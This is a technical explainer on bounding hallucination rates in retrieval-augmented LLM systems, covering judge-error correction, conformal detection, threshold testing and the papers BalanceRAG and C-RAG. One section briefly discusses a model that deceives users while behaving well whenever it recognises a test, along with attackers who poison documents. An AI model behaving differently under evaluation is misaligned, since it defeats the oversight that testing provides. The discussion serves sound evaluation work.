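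Hallucination may be rare in a good system, which is a possible objection to the third premise. Published rates vary widely, but some are only a few percent. Rarity doesn't prevent us from setting a ceiling, since a sample of 300 answers with no hallucinations already gives a ceiling of 1.0%. It does make a detector harder to calibrate. At a hallucination rate of 5%, 300 labelled answers include about 15 hallucinated ones, but at 1% they include only about three, which is far too few to estimate a detection rate.

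### Failures that happen once in a million

Suppose the operator is worried about a harm that should happen at most once in a million answers. If it happened exactly that often, the chance of seeing it in 300 answers would be 0.03%, so not seeing it would be almost no evidence. A 95% bound of one in a million takes about 3 million answers without the harm. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, that is 250,000 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300 answers.

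Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, approach rare failures one prompt at a time. They define the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, as the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If every response has the same independent probability p of being unsafe, then

P(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L − 1).

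With p at one in a million, there is a 90% chance of getting at least 105,000 safe responses first. Nobody can sample that many for every prompt, so the method predicts a lower bound on T from the prompt:

1. Sample responses to a set of training prompts, have an automatic classifier mark the unsafe ones, and train a model to predict how T depends on the prompt.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, either skip it or sample up to the predicted number of responses, with a cap. Weights compensate for the skipped prompts.
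3. Choose the highest set of predictions for which no more than an estimated 10% of prompts produce an unsafe response sooner than predicted.

Davidov and colleagues tested this on 99,442 sentences, using the first half of each as the prompt for a small Llama model. They generated about 30 million responses and used a classifier to label them for toxicity. The calibrated bounds held for close to the intended 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget.

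Each prompt gets its own bound, but the 90% guarantee is an average over prompts, so it may not hold for prompts selected because their bounds are the highest. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones, and it covers toxicity only as the classifier labels it. The test sampled at most 2,400 responses per prompt. If a prompt's risk is constant, a 90% chance of reaching 2,400 responses without an unsafe one corresponds to a risk of about one in 23,000 per response, so even this large experiment did not come close to testing risks as low as one in a million.

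### Safe trials on realistic questions

A test question about refunds takes few resources to run, and no customer relies on the answer. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a system that recommends responses to cyberattacks, which can include shutting down compromised machines or redirecting network traffic. Trials of this system are riskier because a bad recommendation could interrupt services on a live network. The researchers evaluated it on logs of past incidents.

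They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of a hallucinated recommendation has an upper bound that more planning time can make arbitrarily small. During planning, the language model predicts the outcome of each candidate action, so an error in the model could affect both the action and its evaluation. Using a labelled sample requires less trust in the model, but the sampled questions must, above all, resemble those customers ask.

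Test questions written by staff often don't match what customers ask, because staff know the policy and may phrase questions more clearly. The operator can avoid this by sampling real questions from the log, together with the retrieved text and the answer. The resulting bound still applies only to the system and period that the sample covers, so the operator needs a new sample after a change to the model, prompt or documents.

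### Whether the system can lower the rate

A system can always avoid hallucinating by declining every question, so any report of its hallucination rate should also give its answer rate.

Mohandas's method, chance-constrained inference, decides separately for each question whether to decline. It samples answers one at a time, and an automatic check marks each as valid or invalid. After n samples, let R̂ₙ be the share of invalid answers. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share for that question stays within

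rₙ = √(ln(2 log₂(2n) ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

of R̂ₙ for every n at once, so stopping early does not invalidate the result. If R̂ₙ + rₙ is no higher than the allowed risk, the system generates one more answer and returns it. If R̂ₙ − rₙ is above the allowed risk, or the sampling limit runs out, the system declines.

In tests with an allowed risk of 40% and a limit of 40 samples, the system answered all of the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. However, the published averages do not fit the formula, which at 40% requires at least 17 samples to certify a question, even if all are valid. The paper reports an average of 9.3 for easy questions. At an allowed risk of 1%, each question would require about 32,300 valid samples, which is impractical for customer service.

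Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeat the same task several times and have a judge choose among the answers. They study tasks with one definite solution, such as finding a particular word in a text. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of hallucinated ones. An answer picked at random from the accepted ones is hallucinated with probability

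(0.1 × 0.25) ÷ (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 3.6%.

If a majority of 17 further votes must also accept the answer, the probability falls to 0.05%. The rates measured in the experiments matched such predictions, but the judge there was a program that flipped the correct label at random a quarter of the time, so its mistakes were independent by design. A real judge that overlooks the exclusion of sale items will probably overlook it again in most of the 17 votes. If every vote repeated the first one, the probability would stay at 3.6%.

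Repetition and declining to answer can lower the hallucination rate, but the size of the reduction depends on assumptions about the model and the judge. The operator should measure the rate again after the change, using answers that were not used to choose the change.

### When a judge labels the answers

The second premise is the most likely to fail. Human annotators sometimes disagree, and they can label only a sample of the answers. An LLM judge can label thousands more, but the resulting count is of answers the judge flagged, which may differ from the answers that contain hallucinations.

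The judge may even be counting something other than hallucination. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency. A judge compared the assistant's answers with what human staff had done to resolve the same tickets. The assistant could only propose a fix, not carry it out, and the judge marked it down for that. This produced a false hallucination rate of 60%, which the developers discovered when people checked 20 of the verdicts.

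A judge with the right instructions still makes mistakes. Let π be the true hallucination rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. The judge flags a share a of all answers, made up of the hallucinations it detects and the supported answers it wrongly flags:

a = πd + (1 − π)f.

Suppose the true hallucination rate π is 10%, and the judge flags d = 67% of hallucinated answers and f = 1% of the others. It then flags a = 0.067 + 0.009 = 7.6% of all answers, because it misses hallucinations in 3.3% of answers and raises false alarms on 0.9%. Judging more answers would make the 7.6% estimate more precise but would not correct this error. With 10,000 judged answers, an operator who treated the judge's labels as correct would calculate a 95% upper bound of 8.0%, which is below the true rate.

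The same judge can also give an estimate that is too high. If the true rate were 1%, a would be 1.7%, because most of the flags would be false alarms. The estimate is too high when π is below 2.9% and too low when π is above it.

To correct the error, subtract f from both sides of the equation, which gives a − f = π(d − f), and divide:

π = (a − f) ÷ (d − f).

In the example, the correction gives (0.076 − 0.01) ÷ (0.67 − 0.01) = 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The correction requires d to be higher than f, and it becomes unstable when the two are close, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

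A very low detection rate can make a bad system look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that carry out transactions for users and found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. If a judge caught a fifth of individual failures and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. The paper notes that a reported rate of 0% gives no upper bound on the true rate unless human labels show what the judge can detect.

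### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

An operator has to estimate d and f from answers that both people and the judge have labelled. If m₁ of these answers are hallucinated, m₀ are supported, and the judge alone labels another n answers, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate becomes

[a(1 − a)/n + π²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] ÷ (d − f)².

The first term shrinks as the judge labels more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. With 300 human labels, 30 of them hallucinated, and 10,000 judged answers, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. If the operator knew d and f exactly, the standard error would be 0.4 points. About two-thirds of the variance comes from estimating d, because only 30 answers contribute to that estimate.

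Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing how many answers of each kind to label. With about 100 hallucinated and 200 supported answers, the standard error in the example would fall to 1.3 points. But the operator cannot find the extra hallucinations by checking only the answers that the judge flagged, because the judge would then appear to detect every hallucination.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a pass-or-fail test. The operator chooses a maximum hallucination rate α and calculates the share of answers the judge would flag if the true rate were exactly α. A system passes if the judge flags less than that share minus a safety margin, which is larger when there are fewer human labels. In the example, setting α at 15% gives a limit of 8.6%, so a system with 7.6% of its answers flagged would pass. Setting α at 12% lowers the limit to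 7.0%, and the same system would fail even though its true rate, 10%, is below α.

The paper presents this as a finite-sample guarantee, but its theorem allows an additional error that disappears only as the sample sizes grow. For rare failures or very small calibration sets, Feng and colleagues suggest exact methods such as Clopper–Pearson.

They also derive when using a judge is better than relying on the human labels alone. When the true rate and the limit are both near 10%, the judge in the example meets their condition. When both are 1%, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.2% to meet it.

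The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration answers and on the new ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to compare pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. The researchers repeatedly resampled both the papers and the judge's error rates, so their intervals reflected uncertainty in both. A shop could similarly resample whole conversations. But resampling cannot test whether the error rates carry over. Some of the study's comparisons were between two human reviewers, a type missing from the calibration set, and the paper calls its assumption that the rates carry over to them "plausible but untested".

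### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the same two sets of labels without estimating d and f. It starts with the judge's rate on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the small one:

estimate = a + (human rate − judge rate, both on the human-labelled answers).

Suppose people find 30 hallucinated answers among 300, and the judge flags 20 of those 30 plus 3 supported answers. The human rate is 10.0% and the judge's is 7.7%, a difference of 2.3 points. If the judge flags 7.6% of the 10,000 other answers, adding this difference gives an estimate of 9.9%. The method works well when the judge usually agrees with people, because the differences between human and judge labels then vary less than the human labels do.

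The next table compares the methods when the true rate is 10%, assuming that every estimate except the uncorrected one is exactly 10%. The bounds use a normal approximation.

| Method | Standard error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 0.3 points | 8.0% (too low) |
| 300 human labels alone | 1.7 points | 12.8% |
| Corrected for d and f | 1.6 points | 12.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2 points | 12.0% |

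Adding 10,000 answers labelled by the judge helps only modestly, even if its false alarm rate is 1%. With the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured on RAGTruth, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 2.0 points for pplx and 3.9 for gpt-6-sol, both larger than with the human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference would reduce these to 1.4 and 2.6. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With the best weight, the standard error for gpt-6-sol would be 1.6 points, slightly smaller than with the human labels alone.

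Results from other studies are also mixed. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. For all seven, human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected one. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods usually certified good systems more often than their test did, but they prefer their test because it shows how good the judge is.

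Prediction-powered inference is more vulnerable to a change in the hallucination rate. Suppose the true rate doubles to 20% while d and f stay the same. The judge then flags 14.2% of answers. Correcting for d and f gives 20%, but prediction-powered inference, which adds the old average difference of 2.4 points, gives only 16.6%. For the same reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each answering model, whereas an operator can reuse estimates of d and f for a different model if the judge's error rates don't change. That condition is doubtful if the new model makes subtler mistakes.

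### Accepting only the judge's confident verdicts

An operator can accept only the judge's most confident verdicts and bound the error rate among them, instead of correcting for all of the judge's mistakes. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for judges that decide whether an answer is correct. The method measures the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities the judge assigns to "True" and "False", and accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and tries again, with a second threshold. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and the case goes to a person.

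The chosen pair of thresholds accepts the most verdicts while keeping the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on their error rate below the permitted rate. The bound is calculated from the number of accepted verdicts and the number of errors among them in a labelled calibration set.

With a permitted error rate of 20%, the framework accepted between 14% and 100% of verdicts, depending on the models and the question set. In one case, allowing a web search raised the share from 7% to 82%. With a permitted rate of 5%, it accepted at most 21% of verdicts, and often almost none. Measured error rates stayed at or below the permitted level, but they don't account for labelling mistakes by the language model that supplied the "correct" labels by comparing answers with a reference.

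The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs on the calibration data, so some pair may look safe by luck. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 1,000 calibration examples there could be a million pairs, and to certify an error rate of 5% the operator would then need at least 328 accepted verdicts without an error, instead of 59.

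A bound on wrong verdicts is also different from a bound on hallucinations. If the judge flags 5% of the answers it rules on and at most 5% of its verdicts are wrong, up to 10% of those answers could be hallucinated. The answers on which it abstains still need human labels. To estimate Y, the second attempt should use a stronger judge or a closer reading of D instead of a web search. A web page can show that the card refund is real, but not that the policy mentions it.

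### Rare, severe and deliberate failures

A ceiling on Y also applies to any narrower kind of hallucination. If at most 1% of answers are hallucinated, at most 1% contain an invented drug dose. But in 100,000 answers, that ceiling allows anywhere from zero to 1,000 with an invented dose. To narrow that range, an operator would have to count those answers separately, often with a larger sample than Y requires.

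Some severe failures are not hallucinations. Suppose the search retrieves another customer's file and the system reads out her address. D supports every word, so Y is 0. The same is true if someone plants a false refund policy in the document collection and the system repeats it faithfully.

The bound also applies to questions drawn at random, not to ones an attacker chooses. An attacker who finds one wording that reliably produces a false promise can keep using it, even if it never appeared in the sample. As Davidov and colleagues note, an attacker can also revise the prompt after each unsuccessful attempt, so the system's chance of failing changes from one attempt to the next.

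A model that deliberately misleads users could behave well for any number of trials if it recognised them as tests. Sampling answers from live use makes this harder, because there is no separate test to recognise, but 300 ordinary answers would still miss behaviour that occurs only in one unusual situation. The record of q, D and r also contains no evidence of intent. Y is 1 whether the model misread the policy or misrepresented it on purpose, so a lower hallucination rate is not evidence that a model is less inclined to deceive.

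## Guarantees from flagging answers and from declining to answer

An operator with a detector can seek a guarantee about the detector's decisions as well as about the system's overall hallucination rate. One possible guarantee is that the detector flags at least 95% of hallucinated answers. Another is that at most 5% of the answers it lets through are hallucinated. With α as the permitted share of errors, these are

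P(flag | Y = 1) ≥ 1 − α and P(Y = 1 | no flag) ≤ α.

The first is a share of hallucinated answers, and the second is a share of unflagged answers. A detector can therefore meet the first and fail the second, depending on how many supported answers it also flags. For a hallucination rate π, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the hallucinated share of unflagged answers is

π(1 − d) ÷ [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

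The table applies this to 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, with a detector that flags 95 of those 100.

| False alarm rate | Answers let through | Hallucinated among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 905 | 5 (0.6%) |
| 50% | 455 | 5 (1.1%) |
| 88% | 113 | 5 (4.4%) |
| 95% | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| 100% | 5 | 5 (100%) |

In the fourth row, the detector does no better than flagging 95% of answers at random. In the last row, it flags every supported answer, so any answer it leaves unflagged is a hallucination.

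### A floor on the detection rate

A conformal method can guarantee the detection rate using only hallucinated examples:

1. Collect n answers that people have labelled as hallucinated, and compute the detector's score S for each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Let k be (n + 1)α, rounded down.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the k-th smallest calibration score.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which makes a new hallucinated answer's score equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking of new and calibration scores. The detector misses the answer only if its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score, and so takes one of the lowest k places. This has probability k ÷ (n + 1), which is at most α because k was rounded down. Tied scores can only make a miss less likely.

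With 99 hallucinated examples and α at 5%, k is 5, and the probability that the detector misses a new hallucination is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 examples, k is 0 and the detector has to flag everything. If 5% of a shop's answers are hallucinated, finding 99 examples requires labelling about 2,000 answers.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 99 may contain few low-scoring hallucinations, which puts the threshold too high. In one set out of 20, the threshold would miss more than 9% of hallucinations. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% can use the second-smallest score instead of the fifth. That threshold misses 2% on average, but it flags more supported answers.

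The proof works for any score, however poor. A detector that scored answers at random would also flag about 95% of hallucinations, but it would flag about 95% of the other answers too.

Because the method uses only hallucinated answers, the guarantee still holds if hallucinations become more or less common, but it can fail if the mix of hallucination types changes. Suppose a threshold misses 2% of hallucinations about refunds and 8% of those about deliveries. If the two are equally common, it misses 5% overall, but if deliveries come to account for 90% of hallucinations, it misses 7.4%. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, observed this kind of drift on short factual questions, where the target event was a wrong answer rather than an unsupported one. They trained a classifier to estimate which subject a new question belongs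 to and gave more weight to calibration examples from that subject. Detection rates then stayed close to the target, although the guarantee now depends on the classifier estimating the mix of subjects correctly.

The same ranking argument can be used to limit false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calibrates on prompts that did not lead to hallucinations. It compares each new score with the calibration scores, combines the results for several scores, and keeps the probability of flagging a sound answer at or below α. Supported answers are much easier to collect than hallucinated ones, but this method does not guarantee a minimum detection rate. It would suit a shop whose staff can review only a fixed number of flagged answers, while a hospital might prefer a guaranteed minimum detection rate.

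### The false alarms in "The Semantic Illusion"

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, applied the lower bound on the detection rate to RAG. The bounded event is a missed hallucination. A hallucination here is an answer that is not faithful to the retrieved documents, so the guarantee concerns whether the documents support the answer. The detector averages a score from embedding similarity, a score from an entailment model, and the share of words in the answer that have no close match in the retrieved text.

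With a target detection rate of 95%, the results were:

| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Errors a model wrote on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors models made unprompted | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Errors in GPT-3's biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

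The detection rates are all close to the target, as the proof predicts. On HaluEval, however, some hallucinated answers had very low scores, perhaps because they repeated much of the document's wording. Catching 95% of the hallucinations therefore required a threshold of 0.060. Supported answers averaged 0.302, and every one in the test set scored above the threshold.

If 500 of 10,000 answers were hallucinated, then at the rates measured on HaluEval the detector would flag about 473 of them and all 9,500 supported answers. The roughly 27 answers it let through would all be hallucinations. The operator would do better to ignore the detector and answer a random 5% of questions, since only 5% of those answers would be hallucinated. Sinha acknowledges that in such a case the guarantee is satisfied but "operationally meaningless".

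Lowering the target barely helped. When the detector caught 80.6% of HaluEval's hallucinations, it also flagged 90.2% of the supported answers, more than random flagging would have. On RAGTruth, it did slightly better than random flagging. If 35% of answers there were hallucinated, as in the full test set, the detector would leave about 10% of all answers unflagged, and 19% of those would be hallucinated.

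These false alarm rates are ordinary measurements, although the paper's subtitle calls them "certified limits", because the conformal proof covers only the detection rate. On RAGTruth, the detector flagged 57 of 65 supported answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77.2% to 94.5%. Sinha divides these 65 answers by model family and by task and concludes that the failure does not depend on either, but the groups are too small to establish that. WikiBio has even fewer supported examples, since about 92% of its 238 biographies contain errors.

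The paper also rounds k up instead of down, which breaks the proof. With 629 calibration examples, k becomes 32 instead of 31, and the permitted miss rate rises from 5% to 5.08%, which hardly matters. With ten examples, rounding up would allow a miss rate of 9.1%, whereas under the correct rounding the operator must flag every answer.

More seriously, the paper counts HaluEval's prompted errors as "real" hallucinations. Only RAGTruth and WikiBio test the detector on errors that models made on their own.

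Sinha also tests detectors described in the paper as state-of-the-art, but two are approximations. The "ReDeEP style" detector compares attention to the document with attention to the answer itself, and it flagged every supported answer. The real ReDeEP also measures what the model adds from memory, so this result does not show how the real method would perform. A stand-in for HALT-RAG, a method that combines entailment models, had a false alarm rate of 57% at a detection rate of 93.2%. That is poor, but much better than the embedding scores' false alarm rate of 100%.

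The paper's main positive result is that GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of HaluEval's supported answers. But it caught just 67% of the hallucinations, and Sinha did not calibrate it. At the same detection rate, embeddings had a false alarm rate of about 78%. The judge's false alarm rate at 95% detection is unknown, because it answered with a single word and gave no score with a threshold to adjust. An operator who needed 95% detection from those verdicts would have to flag about 85% of the answers the judge passed, chosen at random, which would raise the false alarm rate to 86%. A judge that returned a probability could be calibrated like any other detector.

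gpt-6-sol, a better detector, reached a similar detection rate on RAGTruth with a much lower false alarm rate of 28.8%. This suggests that Sinha's results are due to weak scores, not a weakness in conformal calibration.

### A ceiling on errors among accepted answers

In selective answering, the system returns an answer only if its score is low enough and otherwise declines. The operator then wants to limit the error rate among the accepted answers,

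R(t) = P(Y = 1 | S ≤ t),

where t is the highest score that the system accepts. If people label a random sample of answers and n of them score at or below t, the number of hallucinated answers among those n gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on R(t). The operator can use the threshold if the bound is no higher than α.

The sample must contain supported and hallucinated answers in their natural proportions. R(t) depends on how common hallucinations are, unlike the detection rate.

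Suppose a shop wants at most 5% of its accepted answers to be hallucinated and considers three thresholds. The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of seeing this few hallucinations or fewer if the true rate were exactly 5%.

| Accept if S is at most | Accepted | Hallucinated | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
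| 0.3 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 6.4% | 26% |

The loosest threshold has an observed rate below 5%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%. Each of the other two thresholds would pass if the shop had considered no others.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

A 95% bound fails up to 5% of the time. If an operator tested 20 unsafe thresholds on separate samples, the probability that at least one would pass as safe could reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Thresholds tested on the same sample share most of their accepted answers, so the probability is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. An operator who picks the loosest threshold that passes is likely to pick one that passed by luck.

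*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that its true error rate exceeds α, and a small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis. The procedure certifies a set of thresholds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all have true error rates of at most α. The operator can then choose any of them, including the one that lets the system answer the most questions, without a further correction.

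The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With δ at 5% and three thresholds, the shop can certify a threshold only if its p-value is at most 1.7%, so it could not certify any of the three.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The operator chooses an order before seeing the labels, usually from strict to loose, tests each threshold at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The shop would certify 0.2 and 0.3 and stop at 0.4. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument would no longer hold if the operator continued after a failure, because the procedure could then certify a later unsafe threshold even after rejecting the first.

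A sequence of tests also stops immediately if it starts at a threshold that accepts too few answers. Ten answers, for example, are too few to certify a 5% target, even if all ten are supported. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points if the operator divides δ among them.

### Confidence-interval calibration

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply an upper bound of this kind to answers that language models give without retrieval. The target event is a wrong answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, an answer is wrong if it doesn't match the correct option. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, an answer counts as wrong if its sentence similarity to a reference answer is below 0.6. The uncertainty score is the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers.

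The researchers tested seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters and five targets from 5% to 25%. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times. The next table shows results for three models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The answer rates are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate if it always answers | Answer rate, 5% target | Answer rate, 10% target |
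|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% (no threshold in 34 splits) | 51.7% |

Average error rates among the accepted answers were 3.8% to 4.2% for the 5% target and 8.6% to 9.0% for the 10% target. The only baseline was the same method with Hoeffding's looser bound. For Llama-3.1-8B and the 5% target, this baseline found no threshold in 52 of the 100 splits and answered 53.4% of questions in the other 48.

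Qwen2.5-14B makes fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8B overall but can answer fewer questions at the 5% target. Its semantic entropy apparently separates right answers from wrong ones less well, so the operator has to withhold more answers to remove the same share of errors.

Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm does not match their proof. The proof covers K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at δ/K. The algorithm instead tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, which the algorithm does not do. The measured averages are still mostly below the targets, which is reassuring about these datasets but does not prove that the guarantee holds for the algorithm.

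In one of the few exceptions, with Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a 5% target, the method found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. The guarantee allows this because a run that certifies nothing counts as a success. When most runs certify nothing, a high proportion of the runs that certify a threshold had calibration samples with unusually low error rates by chance. An operator who keeps recalibrating until a threshold appears would therefore have much less than the stated confidence in it.

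### BalanceRAG: answering with retrieval, without it or not at all

Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, calibrate a system with two thresholds. The language model first answers from memory, and the system accepts that answer if its uncertainty is at most t₁. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages and answers again, and accepts that answer if its uncertainty is at most t₂. If both answers are too uncertain, it declines to answer.

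The operator must choose a pair of thresholds, and a grid can contain hundreds of pairs. BalanceRAG uses a method called sequential graphical testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also recommend:

1. Use 40% of the calibration data to choose a promising starting pair, and keep the rest for the tests.
2. Give the starting pair the whole permitted chance of failure, δ, and certify it if its p-value is at most δ.
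3. When a pair passes, divide its share of δ between the two neighbouring pairs that loosen t₁ or t₂ by one step.
4. Continue until no remaining pair passes with the share it has received, then choose the certified pair that accepts the most answers.

With δ at 10%, the starting pair is tested at 10%. If it passes, its two neighbours are tested at 5% each. If both pass, the three pairs one step further out are tested at 3.3% each. Bonferroni would test each of 100 pairs at only 0.1% from the start.

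The researchers used eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared several ways of choosing when to answer over 500 random splits, apparently on TriviaQA. With a target of 10% wrong answers and δ at 10%, the results were:

| Method | Wrong among accepted | Answer rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
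| Adaptive-RAG, not calibrated | 15.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-Route, not calibrated | 13.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Observed error rate below 10% | 10.2% | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Bonferroni | 7.8% | 51.9% | 100% |
| BalanceRAG | 8.9% | 71.8% | 94.2% |

Adaptive-RAG and Self-Route choose between ways of answering but never decline, so comparing BalanceRAG with them mainly shows the benefit of declining. The third method accepts as many answers as possible while the observed error rate stays below 10%. It failed in almost 60% of splits, but it lacks both a confidence bound and a correction for multiple tests, so this result does not isolate the effect of the correction. The most informative comparison is with Bonferroni: BalanceRAG answered 20 percentage points more questions and still met the target more often than the guaranteed 90%.

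BalanceRAG's advantage over ordinary RAG is less consistent. A calibrated system that always retrieves often gave more correct answers than BalanceRAG on SQuAD and Natural Questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, BalanceRAG returned 1,784 correct answers on SQuAD at an 11% target, compared with 1,803 for the system that always retrieves. On TriviaQA at the same target, BalanceRAG returned more correct answers, with 2,288 compared with 2,036.

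BalanceRAG can reduce the use of retrieval even where it does not return more correct answers. It can also bound both the error rate and the share of questions that use retrieval, by requiring the p-value for each to be small. With a 15% error target, capping retrieval at 20% of questions reduced Llama-3.1-8B's answer rate on TriviaQA from 99.6% to 94.5%. A shop could avoid little retrieval for questions about its private refund policy, because a model cannot answer them from memory.

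The event bounded in BalanceRAG is a wrong answer, judged by its similarity to a reference answer, which is very different from an unsupported answer. At a 12% target on TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.2% of questions from memory and 34.5% with retrieval. About 60% of the accepted answers had no retrieved text, so nearly all of those would count as hallucinated under the definition of Y, even when they were correct.

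Even a bound on wrong answers depends heavily on how the researchers decide which answers are correct. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's error rates on TriviaQA before it declines to answer any questions.

| Test of correctness | Wrong without retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 20.2% | 14.8% |
| Entailment model | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| LLM judge, accepting partly correct answers | 12.8% | 26.9% |

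Retrieval appears to reduce errors under the first two tests but to double them under the judge. Jia and colleagues report that BalanceRAG controls the chosen error rate once it is recalibrated for whichever test is used. But a guarantee of "at most 10% wrong" under one test may not hold under another, and the paper does not establish which test best matches human judgement.

### C-RAG: the average loss of a whole configuration

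*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) bounds the average loss of a configuration rather than having the system decline individual questions. A configuration fixes how many examples the system retrieves, how many answers it generates for each input, and how different those answers must be from each other.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the average, over new cases, of any loss the operator chooses. If the loss is Y, the risk is the hallucination rate. If the loss can take any value from 0 to 1, the exact binomial bound no longer applies, and C-RAG uses a bound that combines the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities.

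The method gives an upper bound on the average loss of one configuration fixed in advance. It also uses Bonferroni's correction to find a set of configurations that all meet a target loss with the stated confidence. A shop could use this second guarantee to compare systems that retrieve three, five or ten passages and choose the cheapest one that meets the target.

Kang and colleagues tested C-RAG with Llama-2-7B on four tasks: writing email subject lines, writing sentences from given words, and two tasks that involved describing structured data. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and a reference text. The bounds stayed above the measured losses and fell as the number of retrieved examples increased.

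This loss measures neither support nor correctness. Suppose the reference is "You cannot get a refund on sale items" and the system writes "You can get a refund on sale items". The two sentences share seven of their eight words in the same order, so the loss is only 0.125, although the answer is false. A correct answer in different words could have a loss near 1. An average loss of 0.3 also does not mean that 30% of outputs are bad.

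In these experiments, the system retrieves solved examples of similar tasks to show the model what kind of output to write, and the examples need not contain evidence for that output. When the system generates several answers, C-RAG counts only the loss of the best one, so the bound could understate the risk for a customer who receives one of them at random.

Kang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, retrieval probably lowers the bound. The proof uses a single-layer transformer and treats each retrieved example as a single token, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

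Another theorem allows the distribution of new inputs to differ from that of the calibration data by up to a stated Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound rises with this distance and remained useful up to about 0.2 in the experiments. It is guaranteed only if the actual distance is no larger than the stated one, and the operator cannot measure the actual distance before seeing the new questions.

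### Using the ceiling for unsupported answers

Dong and Shinnou's bound and BalanceRAG's tests work with any yes-or-no label, so an operator can replace "wrong" with Y. This requires human labels for whether each answer is supported, and a score that detects lack of support better than semantic entropy does.

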